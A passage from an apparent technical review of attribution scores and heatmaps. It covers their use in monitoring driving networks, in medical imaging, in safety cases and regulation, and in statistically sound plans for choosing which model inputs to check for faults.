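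Recent results are consistent with this reasoning. In September 2026 comparisons of test prioritization methods, coverage-based methods were the weakest in most settings. Those comparisons used coverage to rank cases, which is harder than the task Gerasimou and colleagues designed their measure for, judging whether a whole test set was varied enough.

Variety still has some value in choosing cases. The thousand cases with the lowest confidence may be near-copies that all fail for one reason, and labelling them all would waste most of the budget. A tester could rank cases by confidence and then skip those whose combination already appears on the list. But this method needs its own trial, and general image features might provide variety just as well, as they did for sorting failures.

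### Alarms from unusual heatmaps

A car can't wait for anyone to label its camera images. ThirdEye, which turns heatmaps into a confidence score while a car is driving, is meant to give warning before the car leaves its lane. One version of it uses the same measure that *XMutant* borrowed to weight stretches of road, the average change between consecutive heatmaps of $w \times h$ pixels:

$$D_t = \frac{1}{wh} \sum_{i,j} \left| H_t(i,j) - H_{t-1}(i,j) \right|$$

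A large $D_t$ means that the network has abruptly switched from using one part of the scene to using another, as it might when fog hides the lane markings. But entering a bend or passing under a bridge can also produce a large $D_t$, even when the network is steering well. If 1% of normal frames exceed the threshold and the camera takes ten frames a second, the system raises a false alarm every ten seconds on average, so it has to combine the scores over longer periods. $D_t$ can also stay low during a failure. If the network steadily follows a crack in the road instead of the lane marking, its heatmaps hardly change.

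Uncertainty estimates approach the problem through the output. In an ensemble, $M$ separately trained networks each propose a steering angle $f_m(x)$, and the monitor measures how much they disagree:

$$U(x) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \left( f_m(x) - \bar f(x) \right)^2$$

where $\bar f(x)$ is the average proposal. If five networks propose 2, 3, 2, 3 and 2 degrees, $U$ is 0.24. If they propose −10, 4, 12, 3 and −6 degrees, it is about 61, and the car should slow down or hand over control. A cheaper method runs one network several times with different neurons switched off at random. Both measure disagreement about the steering itself, so a change in the scene that leaves every proposal the same does not raise an alarm.

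*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems Using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compared these two uncertainty methods with heatmap-based prediction and with an autoencoder, a network that flags images it can't reconstruct well. In simulated driving with bad weather and deliberately damaged steering networks, both uncertainty methods predicted failures better than the other two and took less computation. The ensembles caught most failures without false alarms. All the tests used one simulator, so the margin might differ on real roads, but the comparison gives no reason to prefer heatmaps.

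An audit of latent-space monitors, from September 2026, supports the same conclusion. These monitors use a network's internal activations to predict when it will fail, but in the audit the outputs alone predicted failure better than internal access did. This evidence applies to heatmaps only indirectly, because a heatmap is also computed from the network's internal workings but concerns one particular output and records where in the image the evidence lies, which a summary of activations may not. Although the audit doesn't show that heatmaps are useless for predicting failure, it does show that a monitor's success means little until it is compared with the success of a monitor that uses only the outputs.

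Some evidence suggests that heatmaps repeat information already in the network's outputs. As XMutant distorted a digit and the network's confidence fell, the SmoothGrad heatmap became more evenly spread. A monitor that watched for this change would often be detecting low confidence, but more slowly than by reading it from the output. A steering network usually outputs one angle and no confidence, so a single output can't serve as the comparison. The ensemble provides the missing estimate but requires training and running several networks.

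Heatmaps could add most when a network is confident but wrong, for instance because it relies on a spurious cue. All the networks in an ensemble may have learned the same cue from the same data, and their predictions would then agree and raise no alarm. An alarm for unusual heatmaps may also fail if the cue was present throughout normal driving, because a heatmap that highlights it would not be unusual.

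## Use in safety-critical systems

The developer of a system that can injure people usually has to convince a regulator or an independent assessor that it is safe enough. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Older forms of this argument are hard to apply to neural networks. In *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?*, Tambon, Laberge and colleagues (2021) contrast neural networks with aircraft software, where the standard DO-178C calls for tests of all the conditions that contribute to a decision. A neural network has no list of such conditions to test, because it learned its rules from data.

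Developers could use attribution scores in a safety case to decide which inputs to check first, to support a claim that the model relies on appropriate evidence (such as lung tissue rather than a hospital tag), or to justify leaving low-scoring inputs unchecked.

### Ordering checks and skipping them

When attribution scores are misleading, using them to order checks wastes time, but using them to skip checks can leave faults in the system. In the trials at Meta, the top-30 lists contained 15 of the 22 corrupted features. Engineers who used the lists only to decide where to start would find the other seven later, but those who assumed that every unlisted feature was sound would miss them.

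Skipping also requires far more evidence. Suppose engineers test a ranking on 20 known faults and find 15 of them in its top half. A random order would do at least that well only 2% of the time, so even this small trial is fair evidence that the ranking saves time. To skip the inputs in a set $U$, the engineers would instead have to show that the expected harm left in them is acceptably small:

$$R = \sum_{i \in U} p_i H_i$$

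Low scores don't put a limit on this sum. They contain no information about $p_i$, and in the worked example on checking priority, the feature with a score of zero could do the most harm. The engineers could check a random sample of the low-scoring inputs, but they would have to check 2,995 and find no harmful errors to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 contains one. That result would not cover new kinds of fault that appear after the sample is taken.

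The evidence needed to claim that a model relies on particular inputs depends on whether heatmaps correctly show which inputs it uses. Researchers have tested the accuracy of heatmaps most directly in medicine.

### Heatmaps and radiologists' markings

In a widely used Stanford benchmark, two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding on chest X-rays, and three others marked the same images separately to show how closely experts agree. The researchers compared seven attribution methods with the first group's outlines, and all seven located the findings less well than the second group of radiologists. Grad-CAM did best, but its highest-scoring pixel fell inside the outline 29% less often than the point a radiologist chose, and 66% less often for lung lesions. The gaps were largest for small or irregular findings. Grad-CAM did better than the radiologists on atelectasis and consolidation when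 the comparison used the overlap of whole outlines.

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used part of the same benchmark to test two networks trained on X-rays from another hospital. Across 520 findings, the heatmap's hottest pixel was inside the finding's outline 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer, compared with 88.8% for radiologists. Results varied widely by finding. The convolutional network's heatmaps located an enlarged heart 96.4% of the time at the training hospital, but thickening of the lung's lining only 5.3% of the time at two hospitals in Hanoi.

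Some studies are more favourable. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports that the heatmap's hottest point fell on the tumour 91% of the time. Three radiologists read 912 CT images without heatmaps and then again with them. Their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%, and they read about 25% faster. Because the heatmaps always came second, familiarity with the images could explain part of both gains. The paper describes no group that read the images twice without heatmaps.

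*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (Bigolin Lanfredi, Arora and colleagues, 2021) compared heatmaps with the eye movements of five radiologists. On one measure, Grad-CAM heatmaps matched the radiologists' gaze about as well as the radiologists' gaze matched each other's. However, radiologists also look at healthy regions to rule out disease, so their gaze shows where they searched, not necessarily what decided the diagnosis.

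### When a heatmap misses the lesion

Poor overlap between a heatmap and the object being detected can mean that the score is wrong or that the model relies on other parts of the image. In the Stanford comparison, the classifier was excellent at detecting tubes, pacemakers and other devices, with an AUROC of 0.969 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), yet the heatmap's hottest pixel fell on the device only 35.5% of the time. The heatmap could be right if the model recognized devices from something that accompanies them, such as the patient's position, but it was wrong if the model used the devices themselves.

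Coarse resolution is another possible cause. Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network produces a 10 × 10 map, so each cell covers 1% of the image. When software stretches that map to full size, the hottest point can land beside a small nodule even if the nodule activated the right cell.

Editing the image can help to show whether a heatmap has exposed a spurious cue or is wrong about what the model used. For example, a heatmap for a collapsed lung might mark a chest tube, which doctors insert to treat that condition. A tester can digitally remove the tube in one copy of the image and replace the collapsed area with healthy lung in another. If only removing the tube lowers the model's score for a collapsed lung, the heatmap correctly exposed a spurious cue. If only replacing the collapsed area lowers it, the heatmap was wrong. As in removal tests, the edits have to look realistic.

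A heatmap is weak evidence that a model uses the right parts of an image, because the overlap between the heatmap and those parts may reflect the attribution method rather than the model. A developer who rejects a model because its heatmap overlaps poorly with the lung may be discarding a good model, and one who accepts a model because the overlap is good may be relying on a score that marks the lung whatever the model does.

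### Repeating the result

*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested eight attribution methods on two medical datasets. Five methods failed the weight-randomization check on one dataset, and two failed it on the other. The paper also tested whether heatmaps stayed similar between two training runs of the same network design (repeatability) and between different designs (reproducibility). Most methods did worse on both than networks trained specifically to locate abnormalities, and all eight failed at least one of the paper's criteria. The paper recommends using such localization networks when a doctor needs to know where the abnormality is. These networks suit a safety case better because the location is an output that a developer can test directly.

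Newer results are mixed. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of heart recordings, the maps from most methods lost nearly all correlation with the original maps when the researchers randomized the network's weights. Maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad and Guided Backpropagation kept some correlation even after complete randomization. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions* compared heatmaps from glaucoma networks trained on different parts of the same data. For two of the four network designs, the median correlations were generally between 0 and 0.25.

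Like the unstable rankings after retraining, such differences may be correct if the networks use different evidence, but a developer then can't reuse one version's heatmaps in the safety case for the next. Even for a single version, a heatmap may not reveal a drop in performance. *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues) reports that the AUROC of a commercial chest X-ray prototype fell by 8.6% on altered images while its heatmaps stayed the same. Experts asked to identify altered images were right less than 44.8% of the time.

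### Can a heatmap reveal a wrong diagnosis?

Doctors need to know whether this patient's result is wrong, and a heatmap could help with that even if it located lesions imperfectly. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 25,554 X-rays from the training hospital, Stanford and Hanoi. They asked whether wrong findings had less plausible heatmaps than correct ones, measuring plausibility as

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}$$

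If the chest covers 60% of an image and receives 90% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.5. The alternative signal was the model's confidence, measured as the distance between its output and the threshold for reporting a finding. The table covers findings that the convolutional network reported. The middle columns show the probability that a correct finding had a higher value than a wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows how this probability changed when the researchers added $E$ to an error detector they had fitted at the training hospital. That detector used confidence and whether the model's outputs for the original and mirrored images agreed.

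| Hospital | Plausibility ($E$) | Confidence | Effect of adding $E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |

For the transformer, adding $E$ changed the result by less than 0.005 at every hospital. Both networks had passed the weight-randomization check, but their heatmaps were still not useful for finding errors.

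Chapagai and colleagues say that the link between plausibility and correctness reversed between hospitals, but "appeared" would be more accurate, since 0.484 is barely distinguishable from chance. The Hanoi result also came largely from which findings the model reported there. Within single findings, plausibility was close to useless at both sites. Still, a hospital that adopted the detector would have received worse warnings than from the version without heatmaps.

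Heatmaps did help somewhat with findings the model had missed. After the researchers refitted the detector with local labels, adding $E$ improved detection of these findings by 0.024 to 0.052 in three comparisons. Refitting requires labelled cases from the new hospital, which Chapagai and colleagues would rather use to adjust the reporting thresholds. The unadjusted thresholds caused a more serious failure. The convolutional network detected 42.4% of fluid-filled lungs at the training hospital but 0.8% at Stanford, although it still ranked those patients well above most others.

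$E$ is a crude measure because a heatmap on the left lung scores as well as one on the right, even if the disease is only in the right lung. A radiologist would notice the mismatch, but the researchers did not test how radiologists use heatmaps at a new hospital. Their results rule out this automatic check but do not show how useful heatmaps are to an expert.

### What laws and standards require

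For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act requires enough transparency for the organizations using a system to interpret its output (Article 13), but it does not name attribution methods or prescribe any other method of interpretation. It also requires human oversight (Article 14) and data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible (Article 10). Article 15 covers accuracy and robustness.

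*The Attribution Impossibility* argues that Article 13(3)(b)(ii) of the EU AI Act requires providers to disclose unstable feature rankings as a known circumstance that may create risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. But point (ii) covers circumstances that affect accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, and two models can be equally accurate while ranking features differently. Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights fall under point (iii), which fits the argument better if people act on the rankings, for example when a bank uses them to tell applicants why it refused a loan.

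The other rules differ in how much they say about explanations:

| Source | Explanations | Data and testing |
|---|---|---|
| EASA, the EU aviation regulator: machine-learning guidance (first issued in 2021, extended in 2024) | Asks for explainability suited to developers and users, and leaves the choice of method to the applicant | Asks for evidence on data, training and testing |
| ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles (2024) | Scope does not specify attribution methods | Covers data quality, testing and the evidence for a safety argument |
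| FDA, the US medical device regulator: machine-learning principles (2021) | Ask for the basis of a decision "when available" | Ask for representative data, independent test sets and monitoring in use |

None of these sources requires attribution scores, so a developer who includes them in a safety case has to show that they support the specific claim they are cited for. A heatmap can't replace the required evidence about data and performance.

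### Supporting evidence or false confidence

Many assurance researchers accept explanations as one kind of evidence among several. *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar et al., 2024), a systematic review, calls explainable AI essential because it helps developers debug systems, regulators inspect them, and investigators trace failures. It describes developers who used heatmaps to identify spurious predictions by a network that locates bus chargers, and then improved the training data. A misleading heatmap would have wasted some of their time, but they could still have tested the retrained network.

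The same review finds that heatmaps, attention maps and Shapley values are neither consistent nor necessarily correct, and are insufficient for regulators and courts. It therefore recommends combining several explanations and monitors in a "Swiss cheese" arrangement, where one layer catches what another misses. This works best if the layers fail independently. Three monitors that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 0.1% if their failures are independent, but up to 10% if they all miss the same errors.

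A heatmap computed from the network it is supposed to check may not add an independent layer. Chapagai and colleagues point out that in their convolutional network, the values of the full map $M$, before Grad-CAM discards the negative ones, add up to the class score $z$ minus its bias $b$, multiplied by the number of positions $N$:

$$\sum_{u} M(u) = N(z - b)$$

The attribution map shows where in the image the model found the same evidence that produced the score. That location could still provide information that the score doesn't, and for reported findings $E$ was almost uncorrelated with confidence. But $E$ was also nearly useless for recognizing errors, because strong evidence for a false diagnosis usually lies inside the chest too. An additional safety check has to catch errors as well as differ from the existing checks.

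Critics argue that unvalidated explanations can do harm by reassuring people. Chapagai and colleagues cite a randomized study in which showing explanations to clinicians did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model. This is a serious objection to putting a heatmap beside each diagnosis as a safeguard, but a weaker one to using heatmaps during development, provided that engineers test every suspicion a heatmap raises and don't treat an ordinary-looking one as a passed test.

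Both sides can agree that a safety case also needs evidence from outside the model. In *From Data Quality to Data Trustworthiness in AI-Driven Software-Intensive Embedded Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) reviewed 27 studies of systems such as vehicles and industrial sensors. They define data trustworthiness as the extent to which verifiable evidence justifies relying on data for a particular task, and treat it as one part of a wider assurance case. The most common approach, monitoring during operation, appeared in 11 studies. Only three addressed the integrity of training data or model updates, and none covered the whole life of a system.

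An error in the training data can become part of a monitor's baseline for normal behavior. In one simulation that Gopinath and colleagues describe, gradual sensor drift during training reduced the share of faults an aircraft model detected from 91.1% to 78.3%. Attribution monitoring has the same weakness. If a pressure sensor read 5% too high throughout training and still does, its attribution scores in service will match those from training and raise no alarm. A calibration record or a second, independent sensor could reveal the error.

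## A checking plan that allows for wrong scores

Engineers can use attribution scores without fully trusting them if the plan includes checks that would expose a bad ranking. For a model with many input features and a limited budget, the steps are:

1. State which errors matter and how much harm they do. "A stale price that moves the forecast by more than 5%" is specific enough to test, but "bad data" isn't.
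2. Group features that fail together or carry nearly the same information, and treat each group as one input.
3. Score the inputs for the deployed model, using a method that passes the weight-randomization check on that model.
4. Change some high-ranked and some low-ranked inputs to plausible wrong values, and measure how much the output changes.
5. Plant faults in a copy of the data and count how many the list catches within the budget.
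6. Spend most of the budget on the inputs with the highest checking priority, $p_i H_i q_i / K_i$, and the rest on inputs drawn at random from the others.

Grouping features helps because a signal shared by several features can drop off the list of inputs to check when its score is divided among them. *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (2026) recommends looking first at scores for groups such as "tire health" when features are correlated, and at single features only as needed. A team that retrains often can also average the scores over several training runs.

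### What to record about the scores

Seven of the ten items in the reporting checklist of Sarpong and Commey can change which inputs a team checks:

| Item to report | How it affects the choice of checks |
|---|---|
| Model and output explained | A list made for one output may be wrong for another |
| Grouping of features and treatment of signs | Splitting a field lowers the rank of its parts, and ranking by signed scores puts large negative ones last |
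| Reference value | A feature at its reference value usually scores zero |
| Meaning of "absent" | A copy that the model never uses may get half the credit |
| Number of samples, random seeds and uncertainty | Inputs near the cutoff may be tied |
| Randomization result | A method that fails gives much the same list whatever the model learned |
| Known weaknesses in this setting | Correlated features may need grouping |

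Suppose the inputs ranked 70th and 71st score 0.052 and 0.050, each with a standard error of 0.004. If the estimates are independent, the difference of 0.002 has a standard error of 0.0057. That difference is too small to justify ordering the two checks by score, so the one that takes less work should come first.

The other three items are the path or sampling strategy, the axioms the method satisfies, and a measure of faithfulness or stability. They matter less once the team has tested the list itself.

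Sarpong and Commey's checklist is a proposal, and they did not design it for choosing which inputs to check. Their example report for a credit-risk model with 14 columns includes the number of reference records (1,000) and a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. It doesn't include how often each column is wrong. A checking team should add these error rates, the cost of each check, and the result of the planted-fault trial.

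### Comparing scores with measured effects

*Evaluating Agentic AI in the Wild* (Pandey, 2026) describes a framework for monitoring AI systems in production and proposes a number that summarizes part of step 4. One such system made correct decisions about risk, but its attribution scores were repeatedly high for geography, even though changing the geography hardly changed the prediction.

To catch such cases, the software takes the $K$ features with the largest attribution weights $w$, blanks each one in turn, and records the changes in prediction $\delta$. The attribution consistency score is

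$$\mathrm{ACS} = \frac{r_s(w, \delta) + 1}{2}$$

where $r_s$ is Spearman's rank correlation. The score is 1 if the two orders match, 0.5 if they are unrelated, and 0 if one reverses the other. The software flags an explanation if the score is below 0.5 and blanking the top feature changes the prediction by less than 0.05.

Pandey tested the score on a simulated risk model that relied mostly on transaction speed and the age of the device:

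| Place of geography in the ranking | ACS | Effect of the top feature | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom, where it belongs | 0.907 | 0.451 | No |
| First | 0.357 | 0.036 | Yes |
| Second | 0.901 | 0.451 | No |

The score was almost as high when geography was wrongly ranked second as when the ranking was correct. An engineer with time for only two checks would have wasted one on geography. Pandey acknowledges that the thresholds are heuristic and need adjusting for each application.

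Whether the software raises a flag also depends on the length of the list. If a useless feature is in first place and the other $K - 1$ features are in the right order, the score is

$$\mathrm{ACS} = 1 - \frac{3}{K+1}$$

This is 0.4 for four features, 0.5 for five and 0.73 for ten. So with five or more features, the software would never flag this mistake, even if the top feature had no effect.

Blanking a feature may also repeat the calculation that produced its score. In the earlier three-feature example of checking priority, the replacement scores of $a$, $b$ and $c$ were 4, 5 and 0. Blanking the features changes the output by those amounts, so the consistency score is a perfect 1. But the plausible errors change the output by 0.4, 0.5 and 5.4. If the engineer uses those effects instead, the consistency score falls to 0.25.

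For this reason, step 4 uses the values a real fault would produce and includes low-ranked inputs, which a test of the top $K$ would leave out. The team should look at the individual effects as well as the correlation. If a low-ranked input changes the output more than most high-ranked ones do, the team should measure more inputs directly before relying on the list.

### A trial with planted faults

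The list may miss real faults even if the scores match the measured effects, so the team should also test the whole list with planted faults. The main result of this trial is the recall at the budget $k$:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{planted faults among the first } k \text{ inputs}}{\text{all planted faults}}$$

With 1,000 inputs and 100 checks, a random order has an expected recall of 10%. That is easy to beat, so the team should also try two alternatives that take little effort: ranking inputs by their past error rate alone, and ranking them by how much their correlation with the output has changed. Vishnampet and colleagues tried the second in trials at Meta and found that a list based on attribution scores caught more faults.

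Where the team plants the faults can decide the result. If it spreads them evenly over all inputs, checking in error-rate order can do no better than chance, even if that order works well in practice. The team should plant most of the faults where the repair history suggests they are likely, plant a second set in inputs that have never failed, and report the results for that set separately.

A small difference in recall may be luck. Suppose the team plants 40 faults, and the score-based list catches 24 while the error-rate order catches 22. If 15 faults are caught by both, nine are caught only by the score-based list and seven only by the error-rate order. If the two orders were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 80% of the time.

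A checking plan can also compare the scores with the same scores shuffled among the inputs. The plan for *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?* (2026), a study of software that ranks lines of code by how likely they are to contain a bug, includes a similar control. The control replaces learned importance scores with random ones to check that an improvement doesn't come merely from disturbing the ranking.

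The same plan included a feature that perfectly separated failing runs from passing ones, to check that the system could pass on evidence about a known fault. In the later version of the study, the researchers report that this feature often received no importance of its own. They instead gave the known faulty lines the largest possible weight by hand. A checking team can likewise assign the maximum score to its planted faults. If an input with that score doesn't reach the engineer's list, the problem is in the software that builds the list.

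### Random checks of low-ranked inputs

A team that checks only high-ranked inputs learns nothing about how many faults it has missed. Suppose it can check only 100 of its 1,000 inputs. It checks the 70 highest-ranked inputs, then 30 drawn at random from the other 930. If none of the 30 has a fault, the fault rate among the 930 is probably low, but it may not be zero.

If a share $u$ of the inputs is faulty, the chance that $n$ random checks find nothing is $(1-u)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit on the fault rate:

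$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For $n = 30$ the limit is 9.5%, so up to about 88 of the 930 inputs could still be faulty. The formula assumes that the draws are independent, but an exact calculation for drawing 30 different inputs lowers the figure only to about 86.

More random checks tighten the limit but leave fewer for the inputs that seem most worth checking:

| Checks by priority | Clean random checks | Upper limit on fault rate | Faulty inputs still possible |
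|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 25.9% | 236 of 910 |
| 70 | 30 | 9.5% | 88 of 930 |
| 40 | 60 | 4.9% | 47 of 960 |
| 0 | 100 | 3.0% | 30 of 1,000 |

A limit of 1% would take 299 clean checks, almost three times the whole budget.

If the ranking works, random checks will find fewer faults than checking the next inputs on the list. Suppose 8% of the inputs ranked 71 to 100 are faulty, compared with 2% of those ranked lower. Checking inputs 71 to 100 would find 2.4 faults on average, while 30 random checks would find about 0.7. The team would find about 1.7 fewer faults with random checks, but would learn whether the list is missing many more.

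Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive the same limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. They assume that each patient has the same chance of the side effect, independently of the others. A checking team meets these assumptions by drawing each input at random from the entire remainder. The limit then holds even if faults come in blocks, as when a broken pipeline corrupts 50 features. But it fails if the team saves time by picking three pipelines at random and checking ten features from each. If the features in a pipeline always fail together, those 30 checks give no more information than three, and the limit rises to 63%.

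The formula also assumes that a check always finds a fault if there is one. If checks find only 80% of faults, the limit rises from 9.5% to 11.9%. The formula counts all faults equally, however much harm they do.

Lawyers and researchers who search large document collections also have to decide how far down a software-ranked list to read. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes sampling the unread documents to estimate "elusion", the share of them that are relevant. Estimating it to within two percentage points takes a sample of 2,399 documents.

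Callaghan and Müller-Hansen (2020), in *Statistical stopping criteria for automated screening in systematic reviews*, point out that even a low share of relevant documents in a large unread pile can mean many missed documents. The same is true of faults. If the 70 priority checks find 20 faults and the 30 random checks find none, up to 88 faults may remain. The priority checks may then have found only 20 of 108 faults, or about 19%.

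If one of the 30 random checks finds a fault, the upper limit rises to 14.9%, or about 138 inputs. Each random check represents 31 inputs, so the best estimate is 31 faults. The team should look for a common cause and extend the checks.

A checking plan should not simply draw new samples until one has no faults. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns that such repeated tests tend to stop when chance has made the result look too good. If the true fault rate stays at 9.5%, a sample of 30 has a 5% chance of containing no faults, but the chance that at least one of five such samples contains none is 23%.

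Instead of splitting the budget in two, a team can give every input some chance of a check. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, study how to estimate an average, such as a candidate's approval rate, when each answer is expensive to collect. One of their methods mixes score-driven and uniform sampling:

$$\pi_i = (1 - \rho)\, s_i + \rho\, \frac{m}{N}$$

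Here $\pi_i$ is the chance of checking input $i$, $s_i$ is what that chance would be if we used the scores alone, $m$ is the number of checks, and $N$ is the number of inputs. With $\rho = 0.3$ and 100 checks for 1,000 inputs, every input has at least a 3% chance of being checked.

The team corrects for uneven sampling by weighting each sampled input by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the scores give a faulty input a one in 1,000 chance, the team will rarely draw it, but when they do it will count as 1,000 inputs, which makes the estimate erratic. With the mixture, it counts as 33 at most.

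In a test on survey data with poor uncertainty scores, sampling by score alone did worse than uniform sampling, and the mixture did better than both. Li and colleagues choose $\rho$ from estimates of the model's errors. Their guarantee that the mixture is never worse than uniform sampling requires large samples and good error estimates. They also aim for an accurate average, so their results support including random checks but don't show what share of the checks should be random.

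### When to measure effects directly

If the model has few features and runs quickly, the team can skip the scores and measure the harm $H_i$ directly. Testing five plausible errors in each of 20 features on 1,000 cases takes 100,000 runs, or under two minutes at a millisecond per run.

Mohammed, Naumann and Harmouch (2025), in *Step-by-Step Data Cleaning Recommendations to Improve ML Prediction Accuracy*, tested a direct approach for choosing which column of a dataset to clean next. Their system, Comet, extrapolates backwards from added errors, as in the earlier example of columns A and B, after corrupting another 1% and then 2% of a column's values. It ranks the columns by

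$$\frac{P - U}{C}$$

where $P$ is the predicted gain in accuracy, $U$ the uncertainty of the prediction, and $C$ the cost of cleaning. The paper's numerical example uses the predicted accuracy itself, 0.88, in place of the gain. A team that copied the example would favour cheap columns that barely improve the model.

On seven datasets with 8 to 40 features, Comet's choices led to F1 scores 1 to 3 percentage points higher on average than those from ordering by Shapley importance, ordering at random, or following a Comet ranking that was never updated. The paper's headline average of 5 points also includes a comparison with an older cleaning method that did much worse. For scaling errors in a survey about contraception, however, the Shapley and random orders generally did better than Comet. The median time for a first recommendation ranged from about two minutes to over an hour, depending on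 the model and the type of error, and it grows with the number of features.

The risk of severe harm is also a reason to measure the effects of errors directly, even when that takes a lot of resources. If one faulty input among the 930 could cause a fatal drug dose, 30 random checks would have only a 3% chance of including it. The team should test plausible errors in every input, then check every input where an error could cause that harm, whatever its score.

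Scores are more useful when a model has thousands of features, each check is slow, and the team can tolerate some missed faults. For 5,000 features, the same direct test would take 25 million runs, or about 29 days at a tenth of a second each. Gradients for the 1,000 cases take only 1,000 backward passes. The team could use them to pick 150 features, add 50 at random, and test these 200 directly in a little over a day. Replacement scores save less time, because computing them takes one run per feature and case.

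The scores also have to improve on the alternative that takes the least work. In the example with 40 planted faults, the first 100 checks on the score-based list found 60% of the faults. A random order would need about 600 checks to find as many, so at two hours per check the list saves about 1,000 hours. But 100 checks in error-rate order found 55% of the faults without any scores. A random order would need about 550 checks to match that, so the error-rate order saves about 900 hours. A team that already keeps repair records would save only about 100 more hours by computing the scores, and even that difference could be due to chance.
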